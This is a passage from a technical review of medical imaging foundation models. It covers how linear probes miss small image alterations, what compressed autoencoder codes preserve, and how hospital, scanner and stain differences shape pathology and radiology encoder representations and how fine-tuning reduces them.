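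In a chest X-ray experiment published in June 2026, Muthyala and colleagues altered one small region in half of their images and trained linear probes to detect the change. The images came from a pool of 492,724 drawn from NIH-CXR14, MIMIC-CXR and an Emory University collection. The smallest alterations were dots and blurred squares a few pixels wide. Larger ones included motion blur in squares of up to 64 pixels, a fine mesh that imitates lung scarring, and a faint bright spot that imitates a hazy patch of lung. The altered regions covered between 0.0003% and 0.39% of the image. For comparison, a lung nodule 4 mm across covers about 0.01%.

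The five frozen encoders were RAD-DINO, two encoders trained on everyday photographs (DINOv2 and the much larger DINOv3), and two trained on medical images with text (BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP). The team ran each image through the encoder once and pooled the output in three ways:

- the class token (MedSigLIP has none, so the team used its built-in weighted summary of the patches);
- the average of all patch tokens;
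- the average of only those patch tokens that overlap the altered region.

The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five encoders on NIH-CXR14.

| Alteration | Share of image | Class token | All patches | Patches at the altered region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 4 by 4 pixels | 0.0015% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 |
| Fine mesh, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.098% | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 |
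| Vertical motion blur, 64 by 64 pixels | 0.39% | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 |

Most class-token scores for the smallest alterations fall within the abstract's range of 0.500 to 0.524, but some results are higher. MedSigLIP reached 0.604 for squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and the highest score for motion blur was 0.788.

Altering the test images had little effect on diagnosis. Probes for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions lost at most 0.0013 AUROC on average, so all five encoders would pass a conventional robustness test.

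### Why whole-image summaries lose small changes

Muthyala and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution: one altered patch has little influence on a summary of hundreds or thousands of patches. A simple calculation gives scores of about the right size. Suppose that an alteration shifts one entry of a patch token by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how much that entry varies between clean images. If the variation follows a bell curve, a probe on that patch has

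```
AUROC = Φ( d / √2 )
```

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A shift of 3 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.98.

Now average the entry over N patches, of which m are altered. The shift shrinks by a factor of N/m. If the patches vary independently, the standard deviation shrinks only by √N, so the new value of d is

```
d_average = d · m / √N
```

An encoder that cuts a 518 by 518 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels produces 1,369 patches. Suppose an altered patch differs from a normal one by three standard deviations (d = 3). If only one patch is altered and the patches vary independently, averaging them all divides d by √1,369, or 37, so d falls to 0.08 and the AUROC for detecting the change is 0.52. With nine altered patches, d is 0.73 and the AUROC is 0.70. Real patches from the same patient tend to vary together, so averaging reduces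 the standard deviation less, and small changes are even harder to detect.

A class token can give some patches more weight than others, but in these experiments it hardly did better than the plain average of all patches. The loss isn't unique to transformers, since a frozen ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained with DINO, also scored 0.500 on the small blurs.

### Are the patch scores too good?

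The near-perfect patch scores for the smallest alterations are hard to believe. To check that the 4-pixel blur was detectable, the team trained a ResNet-50 on the original pixels in a 32 by 32 window around it. That network reached an AUROC of 0.685, while linear probes on frozen patch tokens reached at least 0.994.

Resizing makes the scores more puzzling. BiomedCLIP works on 224 by 224 pixel images, where the blurred square is less than one pixel wide. The fine mesh repeats every 3 pixels in the original image, which becomes every 1.5 pixels at 518 by 518. No image can properly represent a pattern that repeats more often than every 2 pixels, so careful resizing would remove the mesh before the image reached the encoder.

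In a further control, the team resized the images before altering them. A 4-pixel alteration then could not be detected from either the class token or the local patches. For alterations of 16 and 32 pixels, local patches scored between 0.692 and 0.994 and class tokens between 0.505 and 0.895. Local patches still did better, but the gap was much smaller than 1.0 against 0.5.

One possible explanation is a difference in pooling. The paper defines the local average for images with an altered region, which clean images lack. If the software averaged a different number of patches for clean images, the probe could have separated the groups without detecting any blur. The experiment with randomised placement that Muthyala and colleagues list as future work would help settle the question.

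### Small lesions and large ones

The same study also tested real lesions, using 3,543 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. The team used 1,462 boxes for three types of lesion: calcifications (typically 28 by 28 pixels), nodules (45 by 45) and masses (147 by 147). Probes on the class token predicted whether an X-ray contained each type. For each type, the team compared AUROC between images with smaller lesions and images with larger ones.

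Larger lesions were easier to detect in 14 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type, with an AUROC 0.118 higher on average. The largest gap was 0.243, for nodules with RAD-DINO, which had an AUROC of 0.854 for larger nodules and 0.611 for smaller ones. A hospital that relied on the overall AUROC could miss how poorly the system detects small nodules.

To test whether the patch tokens still encoded the lesions, the team trained separate probes to distinguish the radiologists' boxes from random regions of the same size in images without that type of lesion. The table shows the AUROCs averaged over the three lesion types and also lists each encoder's class-token score for the vertical motion blur.

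| Encoder | Motion blur, class token | Lesions, class token | Lesions, patches in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.537 | 0.833 | 0.967 |
| DINOv2 | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.925 |
| DINOv3 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.936 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.527 | 0.708 | 0.919 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.969 |

When the probes received the patches inside the box, every combination scored at least 0.899, and scores were about as high for smaller lesions as for larger ones. The task had changed, so this doesn't show that local patches would close the gap of 0.243. In the box task, the gap for nodules was only 0.045 with RAD-DINO's class token and 0.010 with local patches. The test set also contained only 31 masses.

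The random regions may have made the box task too easy. Some could fall on a shoulder or the background, whereas nodules lie mostly in the lungs. A probe on local patches could then score well partly by recognising lung tissue. The class token is the same wherever the box lies, so a probe on it cannot use this shortcut.

An encoder can be good at detecting blur without being good at detecting lesions. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 differ mainly in their training images, but RAD-DINO's class token was worse than DINOv2's at revealing motion blur and much better at revealing lesions. RAD-DINO's training images may have included some of these X-rays, though without the boxes marking lesions. The team also combined the blur scores into a "small-feature detectability index", on which all five encoders scored between 0.505 and 0.524. They advise against using the index to approve a system, because its ranking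 of encoders does not closely match how much local patches help each one detect real lesions.

### Finding the right patches

A radiologist's box gives the probe the lesion's location, but a system in clinical use has to find the lesion without one. One approach is to learn a weight for each patch and use the weighted average as the representation. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares several such methods on general image encoders and finds larger gains in accuracy when the weights concentrate on the main object. A lesion that covers 0.1% of an X-ray is harder to find than the main object in a photograph.

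*Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) applies a similar idea to medicine. Its encoder, CheXFound, combines a whole-image summary with patch features chosen for each disease, and outperforms earlier encoders on 40 diseases. CheXFound is also large and was trained on a large dataset, so the local features may explain only part of the improvement.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested encoders on X-rays and found that those using 16-pixel patches outlined collapsed lungs better than those using larger patches, both with linear probes and after fine-tuning.

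### What a probe can prove

The chest X-ray experiment shows that a linear probe can miss a detail that is present. For a blur of 8 by 8 pixels, a linear probe on the raw pixels around the blur scored 0.498, whereas a fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 0.983 on the same pixels. A weighted sum of pixels responds to brightness, and blur smooths the texture but barely changes the average brightness. Chance performance on a class token therefore means that a linear classifier cannot use the detail. This is a serious warning for a system that puts a linear classifier on the class token, even if a more flexible classifier could recover the detail.

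A probe's success is weaker evidence, because detecting an artificial blur shows only that the representation contains some trace of it, and that trace may be useless for diagnosis or even harmful. Success on real lesions is more relevant, but AUROC alone does not show how many alarms would be false. For example, if 20 of 1,000 scans contain nodules, a test that detects 90% of nodules and correctly clears 90% of healthy scans would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

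A probe's score also depends on the data used to test it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that good results from linear probes on carefully selected images can hide weaknesses that appear in ordinary clinical use.

### Diagnosing from compressed codes

Researchers can replace the scan with its code and measure how much diagnostic accuracy they lose, rather than probing for one detail at a time. Varma and colleagues did this for MedVAE on eight tasks, training full classifiers with three random seeds each. As a simple baseline, they shrank the scans to the same size with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from its neighbours. The table gives AUROCs for single-channel codes that reduce the area of 2D images 16-fold and the volume of 3D scans 64-fold.

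| Task | Original scans | MedVAE codes | Shrunken scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignancy, mammogram | 0.661 | 0.636 | 0.655 |
| Calcification, mammogram | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.585 |
| Breast imaging category, mammogram | 0.634 | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Bone age, X-ray | 0.802 | 0.846 | 0.818 |
| Wrist fracture, X-ray | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| Spine fracture, CT | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.773 |
| Skull fracture, CT | 0.639 | 0.870 | 0.648 |
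| Knee injury, MRI | 0.699 | 0.684 | 0.664 |

The codes did at least as well as the original scans on five of the eight tasks. The paper reports six, because a different, three-channel MedVAE model matched the original score for malignancy. No single model for 2D images preserved accuracy on all the tasks counted as successes. Many of the original scores are low, particularly for mammograms, so matching them is weak evidence that the codes keep subtle detail.

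The skull fracture result shows why these scores do not directly measure information. An encoder computes its code from the scan, so the code cannot contain more about the fracture than the scan does. The smaller input was probably easier for the classifier to learn from. Chance may also have contributed, since the standard deviation across seeds was 0.063 for the scans and 0.073 for the codes.

Stronger compression did more damage. At a 512-fold reduction in volume, the average score over the three 3D tasks fell from 0.722 to 0.598. For 2D images at a 64-fold reduction, the single-channel codes did slightly worse on average than simply shrinking the images.

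A reconstructed image can closely resemble the original overall and still lose detail needed to detect some findings. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, passed 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, then gave the originals and reconstructions to an existing diagnostic network. The network's internal representations of each pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and a radiologist rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 on average. The AUROC for fluid around the lungs rose slightly, from 0.877 to 0.881, but for lung lesions it fell from 0.766 to 0.728, a drop that the average similarity did not reveal. Only about 77 of the X-rays showed a lung lesion, so some of this drop may be due to chance.

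### The learnability gap

A code can also contain a detail that classifiers struggle to use. The MedVAE experiments tested KL-VAE, an autoencoder trained on photographs. At a 16-fold reduction, KL-VAE reconstructed regions with wrist fractures more accurately than bicubic shrinking did (36.6 against 32.7 decibels). But classifiers trained on its codes detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.711 for the shrunken images.

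Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, designed an experiment to separate missing information from information that is hard to use. They trained classifiers on original images, on codes and on the images decoded from those codes. If y is the diagnosis, z the code and x̂ the decoded image, then

```
I( y ; x̂ ) ≤ I( y ; z )
```

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The decoder receives only the code, so it cannot add information about the patient. If a classifier does better on decoded images than on codes, the code must contain useful information that the code classifier failed to extract.

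The team tested five autoencoders on chest X-rays, skin photographs, chest CT and heart ultrasound. Three came from image generators, and the other two were MedVAE and a version of MedVAE tuned further on each dataset. Balanced accuracy was 18 to 28 percentage points lower for skin lesions, and 6 to 13 points lower for chest X-rays, when classifiers were trained on the autoencoders' codes instead of the decoded images. For heart ultrasound, the difference was not statistically significant.

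Classifiers trained on decoded images did not differ significantly from those trained on the originals. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the codes faithfully preserve diagnostic information, but a non-significant difference does not prove that no information was lost. Tuning MedVAE on the target images significantly improved the classifiers trained on its decoded X-rays and skin photographs, so the untuned MedVAE had apparently lost or distorted some useful detail.

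Tuning hardly helped the classifiers that used codes directly. It raised average reconstruction quality from 29.9 to 38.9 decibels, but average balanced accuracy on codes rose only from 0.370 to 0.374. For one autoencoder, Flux.2, the team also trained the code classifier to imitate an image classifier and added noise to its training codes, but a gap of 4 to 11 percentage points remained.

The team suspects that autoencoders spread diagnostic features over fine spatial patterns and combinations of channels. A decoder learns to undo this arrangement because it trains together with the encoder, but an ordinary classifier has to learn it from the labels. The gap may also arise because the image classifiers started from weights trained on photographs, which suit decoded images better than codes. It also depends on computing time. On a large collection of everyday photographs, with 24 hours of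 training, classifiers on codes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.630 and classifiers on images reached 0.459, because codes were much faster to process.

If a probe scores low on a VAE's latent code, a researcher should also train a classifier on the decoded images before concluding that the encoder lost the diagnostic detail.

### Useful but fragile features

Networks can also rely on easily learned details that change under tiny perturbations. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied these "nonrobust" features in five MedMNIST collections, including tissue slides, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They defined a feature as nonrobust if changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 could make the feature indicate a different diagnosis.

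To test whether these features are useful, the team first trained an ordinary network. They then altered each training image just enough for the network to assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A second network trained on them could learn only from the fragile features, because nothing else in the images matched the labels. On unaltered, correctly labelled test images, its balanced accuracy was 59% for tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 82% for pneumonia (guessing gives 50%).

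The team also trained networks to avoid fragile features, using the loss

```
loss = CE( y, f(x) ) + 5 · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )
```

Here f(x) is the predicted probability of each diagnosis, CE is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and δ is the most damaging perturbation that a search found within the limit. The KL term directly penalises sensitivity in the network's predictions, but not in its representation. The team tested these networks on clean images and on the corrupted versions in MedMNIST-C.

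| Images | Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Penalised sensitivity | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Penalised sensitivity | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five collections, avoiding fragile features cost 2 to 12 percentage points on clean images. On most collections it gained 8 to 33 points on corrupted ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often a hospital receives poor scans. If a share q of the retinal scans resembles the corrupted set, the two networks are equally accurate when

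```
82.9 · (1 − q) + 27.7 · q = 72.6 · (1 − q) + 60.9 · q
```

which gives q of about 24%. For tissue slides the break-even share is about 37%. A hospital with fewer poor scans would make fewer errors with the ordinary network, or could keep that network and reject the poor scans.

Pneumonia was the exception, as penalising sensitivity did not improve accuracy on corrupted chest X-rays, and the network trained only on fragile features performed well on them. A feature that fails under a deliberately chosen perturbation can evidently survive ordinary blur or noise. Mouton and colleagues used one type of convolutional network and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which are too coarse to show most small lesions. They also did not train any network on the MedMNIST-C corruptions, which might have given similar protection with less loss of accuracy on clean images.

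## Comparisons across real hospitals, scanners and stains

Moving to another hospital can change the scanner, sample preparation, patients and labels all at once, unlike simulated blur or noise. Researchers have studied this mostly on pathology slides. Laboratories cut tissue into thin sections and stain them, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple-blue, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner digitises the slide, and software cuts the very large image into small patches for the encoder. Laboratories use different dyes, staining times and scanners. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes a robustness measure, includes sample patches from Utrecht that are visibly more purple than patches of the same kind of tissue from Nijmegen.

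### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

Self-supervised training doesn't distinguish colour differences caused by disease from those caused by staining. In self-distillation, for example, the encoder is trained to produce similar representations for two crops of one image. Both crops have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so recording the stain and scanner helps the representations match. Random colour changes during training make colour less useful for matching the crops, but they leave other traces of the scanner, such as image sharpness.

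Hospital information in a representation is harmless if the diagnostic model gives it no weight. It becomes a shortcut when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Suppose that a representation has two entries. The first, a, averages 1 in diseased patches and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, h, is 1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. If 90% of the training patches from A are diseased but only 10% of those from B, the best possible classifier for these data computes

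```
log-odds of disease = 2·a + 2.2·h
```

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. A typical diseased patch from hospital B has a = 1, so its log-odds are −0.2 and the classifier gives it a 45% chance of disease. Across all diseased patches from B, the classifier would call 54% healthy. With training data balanced between the hospitals, the h term disappears, the typical patch scores 88%, and the classifier misses only 16%.

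The adjustment for hospital would be correct if B's patients really had so little disease, but B may have contributed mostly healthy slides to the collection. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with slides from more than 140 institutions, has an extreme form of this problem. Each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a model that can recognise the code can predict the cancer type without using the tissue itself. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

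### The Robustness Index

In January 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen proposed a measure of how strongly hospitals shape a representation, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For each patch, they find the 50 other patches with the most similar representations, by cosine similarity. They then add up two counts over all patches and divide:

```
Robustness Index = neighbours with the same disease / neighbours from the same hospital
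```

An index above 1 means that disease shapes the neighbourhoods more than the hospital does. Suppose a patch has nine neighbours. Three have the same disease but come from other hospitals, and six have another disease but come from the same hospital. The index is then 3/6, or 0.5.

Neighbours that share both the disease and the hospital count in the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the index towards 1. Adding 41 such neighbours to the example raises it to 44/47, or 0.94, although the other nine neighbours haven't changed. PathoROB, a later benchmark, avoids this with a different formula:

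```
PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)
```

SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease from other hospitals, and OS is the number with other diseases from the same hospital. The example scores 3/9, or 0.33, with or without the extra 41 neighbours. This index runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5, rather than 1, means that disease and hospital are equally influential. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though they share a name.

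De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five hospitals. Virchow2 was the only encoder with an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

A representation with a high index can still encode which hospital a patch came from. A linear probe on Virchow2's class token identified the hospital for 95.7% of patches, but the cancer type for only 78.6%. The index reflects which differences dominate the distances between patches, whereas a probe can detect information that contributes little to those distances.

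The team also tested SRA, an encoder trained on a small collection from a single tissue. A probe identified the hospital from SRA's representations with 69.2% accuracy, the lowest of the encoders tested, but accuracy for cancer type was also the lowest, at 48.6%. As with stability under blur, an encoder may keep little information about the hospital simply because it keeps little information of any kind.

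De Jong and colleagues tested whether hospital information causes errors by examining a classifier that assigns each patch the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours. Its errors come from neighbours with the wrong diagnosis. All five hospitals supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so for these cancers about a fifth of the misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own hospital if hospitals have no influence. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Logistic regression, which can in principle ignore the hospital, tended to fail on the same patches.

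### PathoROB

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published PathoROB in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, where some of the team work, it has four datasets with about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 hospitals. The patches come from three public sources: TCGA, the Camelyon collection of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and a set of oesophageal cancer slides. The team balanced the datasets. One, for example, consists of 94 groups of patches, each with two cancer types from the same two hospitals. Within each group, the hospital does not predict the cancer type, so any clustering by hospital must come from the images.

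All 20 encoders tested showed hospital effects, and probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in an earlier version of the study. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. The correlation between the amount of training data and the index was 0.69. As in the comparison of brain encoders, the encoders also differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

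In a later test of ten encoders with the PathoROB index, GenBio-PathFM scored highest at 0.886, followed by Virchow2 at 0.858. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes its own encoders as the most robust. Aignostics, which co-developed those encoders, also helped create PathoROB, so an evaluation by another group on data from other hospitals would be more convincing.

### The same tissue on different scanners

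A difference between hospitals could come from the scanner, the staining or the patients. Scanning the same slide on several machines isolates the effect of the scanner. The PLISM dataset does this with samples of 46 human tissue types, using 13 staining recipes and seven scanners. This gives 91 large images, one for each combination of stain and scanner, which software aligned and cut into 16,278 matching patches each. For a given stain, every scanner digitised the same tissue section. Each stain needs its own section, so patches with different stains come from adjacent sections, which have the same structure but not exactly the same cells.

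*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots the encoder H-optimus-0's representations of 225 PLISM patches. The representations form a cloud of similar shape for every scanner, but in a different position, so changing the scanner seems to add roughly the same offset to every representation. The plot is two-dimensional and covers only one tissue and one stain.

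Such an offset changes a linear probe's log-odds by the same amount for every patch, w · v, where v is the offset and w is the list of the probe's weights. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC on the new scanner's slides doesn't change. But if w · v is 1, a patch that scored 50% on the old scanner scores 73% on the new one, and some patients will cross the threshold for treatment or further tests. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared identical slides from different scanners. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), calibration changed with the scanner even where AUROC stayed nearly constant. Neither the size of an encoder nor the amount of its training data reliably predicted its robustness, which makes the correlation of 0.69 in PathoROB seem less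 general.

Changing scanners can reduce accuracy as well as calibration. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested detectors for dividing cells on 200 breast tumours and four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner. A measure based on how easily a classifier can tell two scanners' images apart did not reflect these losses.

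The Camelyon slides partly test whether scanners also dominate in ordinary hospital data. They come from five Dutch hospitals, three of which used the same scanner model. Filiot and colleagues found that in Phikon-v2's representations, slides from those three hospitals formed one cluster, while slides from each of the other two hospitals formed a separate cluster. The scanner is the likely explanation, but each of the other two scanners was used at only one hospital, so staining could also have separated those two clusters.

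### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner effects

The simplest fixes do not change the encoder. Stain normalisation recolours each image to match a reference, and batch correction adjusts the representations to remove average differences between hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues found that even using both did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. De Jong and colleagues had anticipated this problem. If patients at one hospital have a higher risk of cancer, the directions in the representation that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode the disease, so removing the hospital directions also damages the disease information.

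Another approach is to train on matched scans. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, introduced ScanGen, which adds a small trainable network after a frozen encoder. A contrastive objective trains the network to bring representations of the same specimen from different scanners closer together and to push representations of different specimens from the same scanner apart. Using 323 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six machines, the team found that ScanGen made predictions of a mutation in the EGFR gene more consistent between scanners. However, they trained the network only for that prediction, so another diagnosis would need its own training.

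Two studies from 2026 modify the encoder itself. In July, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders, using a recipe that they did not disclose. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* described an open method, SPECTRA, and applied it to seven encoders. SPECTRA uses low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer than 5% as many numbers as the encoder contains, and needs no diagnostic labels. At each step, it takes 900 locations from PLISM under two combinations of scanner and stain. For each patch i in the first combination, training tries to pick out the matching patch among all 900 in the second. Apart from an adjustment that changes the weight of some candidates, the loss is

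```
loss = −log( exp(s_ii / 0.07) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / 0.07) )
```

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between patch i in the first combination and patch j in the second. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 899 patches have 0.5, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.25. It approaches 1 as the match becomes more similar or the others become less so. All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so recognising these doesn't help to find the match. Only the tissue does.

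The table compares the PathoROB index for the five encoders that both studies fine-tuned. The "before" values come from Filiot and colleagues, and SPECTRA's developers measured nearly identical values.

| Encoder | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA | Camelyon only, before and after, Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.019 → 0.702 |
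| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.544 → 0.901 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.478 → 0.907 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.703 → 0.933 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 | 0.799 → 0.935 |

SPECTRA raised the index for all seven encoders, with gains ranging from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. Most encoders ended near 0.9 regardless of their starting scores. Some of SPECTRA's gain probably comes from selection, because its developers used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training. In the July study, the index rose for all ten encoders, but the original Phikon still scored only 0.244 on Camelyon after fine-tuning, up from 0.011.

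On Camelyon, Filiot and colleagues also clustered Phikon-v2's representations and compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the presence of cancer. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Before fine-tuning, the clusters agreed somewhat with the hospitals (0.46) but not with cancer (0.00). Afterwards, the agreement was 0.01 with the hospitals and 0.67 with cancer. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

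SPECTRA also improved matching on PLISM, in combinations that included a scanner or stain absent from training. The encoders had to find a patch's counterpart among 256 candidates. Across scanners, the share of correct matches rose from 75–98%, depending on the encoder, to more than 99% for all seven encoders. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue was the same as in training, so these results show that the encoders can handle new scanners and stains, but not that they can do so on new tissue.

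### Did fine-tuning remove useful information?

An encoder could become insensitive to hospitals by discarding biological detail that varies between them. One check for this loss is class purity, the share of a patch's nearest neighbours that have the same diagnosis as the patch. SPECTRA lowered class purity on the TCGA patches by 0.010 to 0.030 for every encoder. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, averaged over the three datasets, hardly changed.

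The index can change greatly while class purity stays almost the same, because most neighbours don't count towards it. On Camelyon, 94.2% of the neighbours of Phikon-v2's patches had the correct diagnosis before SPECTRA, although the index was only 0.023. At most 5.8% of neighbours, then, had a different diagnosis and came from the same hospital. The formula for the index implies that no more than about 0.14% had the same diagnosis and came from another hospital. The index therefore depended on fewer than 6% of the neighbours, and nearly all the rest shared both diagnosis and hospital. A classifier can do well with such neighbours at hospitals in its training data, but a new hospital has no training patches, so its patches have to match those from other hospitals.

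Fine-tuning mostly improved results on other tasks. With SPECTRA, average AUROC over 38 slide classification tasks, such as detecting mutations and grading tumours, rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017. Filiot and colleagues report gains on most benchmarks and conclude that there is no trade-off, although one encoder, H0-mini, became slightly worse on a collection of patch-level tasks.

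The clearest losses with SPECTRA were on TCGA-uniform, a task with 32 cancer types. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. TCGA's site codes reveal the cancer type, so an encoder that no longer recognises hospitals should lose some accuracy on this task even if it keeps all the biology. Losing biological detail would also lower accuracy, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. A test on the same cancer types from hospitals outside TCGA could separate them, because accuracy there should not fall if the encoder has lost only its ability to recognise hospitals.

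Average calibration error also rose for four of the seven encoders, and for three of them the rise exceeded the variation between training runs. On a set of breast images, UNI2-h's calibration error rose from 8.4% to 23.4%, while its F1 score improved by 2.4 points. These figures are imprecise because the set has only 132 test images, but a hospital that adopted a fine-tuned encoder would need to recalibrate its diagnostic model.

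### Brain MRI and other radiology

Radiology images carry similar traces of their origin. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) combined brain MRI scans from two British research projects, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, using 296 people from each and matching the groups by age and sex. Even after careful preprocessing, a classifier identified which project a scan came from with very high accuracy. The team then trained classifiers to predict sex and found that existing harmonisation methods left enough scanner bias to make accuracy estimates too high.

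*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applies negative controls to brain MRI encoders and reports that a probe can identify the site before any pretraining. An untrained network still transforms its input, so two scans that differ in brightness or sharpness will usually produce different outputs. A probe that identifies hospitals from a trained encoder's output therefore doesn't show that training taught the encoder to recognise scanners. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a probe on an untrained encoder.

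How much a change of scanner reduces performance depends on the type of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found a drop in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. On average, the drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and very small for CT. The paper suggests that scanner settings affect the appearance of some types of image more than others. For example, CT brightness follows a fixed physical scale, whereas ordinary MRI brightness has no standard unit.

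### Fetal ultrasound with a hospital held out

*Focus on What Matters* (Abbes, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies an autoencoder on 2,028 ultrasound images from three hospitals. The images show the nuchal translucency, a thin pocket of fluid at the back of a fetus's neck. Doctors measure its thickness because a thick pocket can indicate Down syndrome or a heart defect. The encoder compresses each image into 128 numbers. The first phase of training rewards overall similarity between the image and its reconstruction, and the second phase adds penalties for errors in brightness and edges around the fluid.

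The team held out each of the three hospitals in turn, training on the other two and testing on the third. The second phase reduced the brightness error around the fluid by about 6% at hospital 3, 12% at hospital 2 and 17% at hospital 1. This is good evidence that the refinement carries over to new sites. The study did not test whether doctors or software could measure the fluid more accurately from the reconstructions, which is what matters for screening.

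Abbes and colleagues also argue that the second phase made the code less specific to each hospital, but their evidence is weak. They trained a probe to tell the two training hospitals apart and applied it to images from the third. Neither answer could be correct for those images, so they measured the probe's confidence, which cannot fall below 0.5 with two options.

| Unseen hospital | Probe's confidence after phase 1 | Probe's confidence after phase 2 | AUROC for detecting the unseen hospital, after phase 2 |
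|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.868 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.749 |
| Hospital 3 | 0.556 | 0.541 | 0.996 |

Confidence fell only for hospital 3, and by less than its standard deviation over five training runs. The last column gives the results of a separate test, which used each code's distance from the training codes to detect images from the unseen hospital. Hospital 3 was the easiest to detect, although the probe was least confident about it. Its codes must have differed from those of both training hospitals in directions that the probe did not use. A hospital probe's low confidence therefore does not show that the code is free of hospital information.

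### Separating scanner, stain, patients and labels

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is not enough to identify its cause. Each of these designs holds some factors fixed and lets others vary.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| PLISM, same stain on two scanners | Patient, tissue section, stain | Scanner |
| PLISM, two stains on one scanner | Patient, tissue sample, scanner | Stain, and the exact cells |
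| PathoROB | Balance of diagnoses between hospitals | Scanner, stain, tissue preparation, patients |
| Cam-CAN and UK Biobank | Age, sex | Scanner, scan settings, how the projects recruited people |
| Fetal ultrasound | Type of view | Machine, operator, patients |

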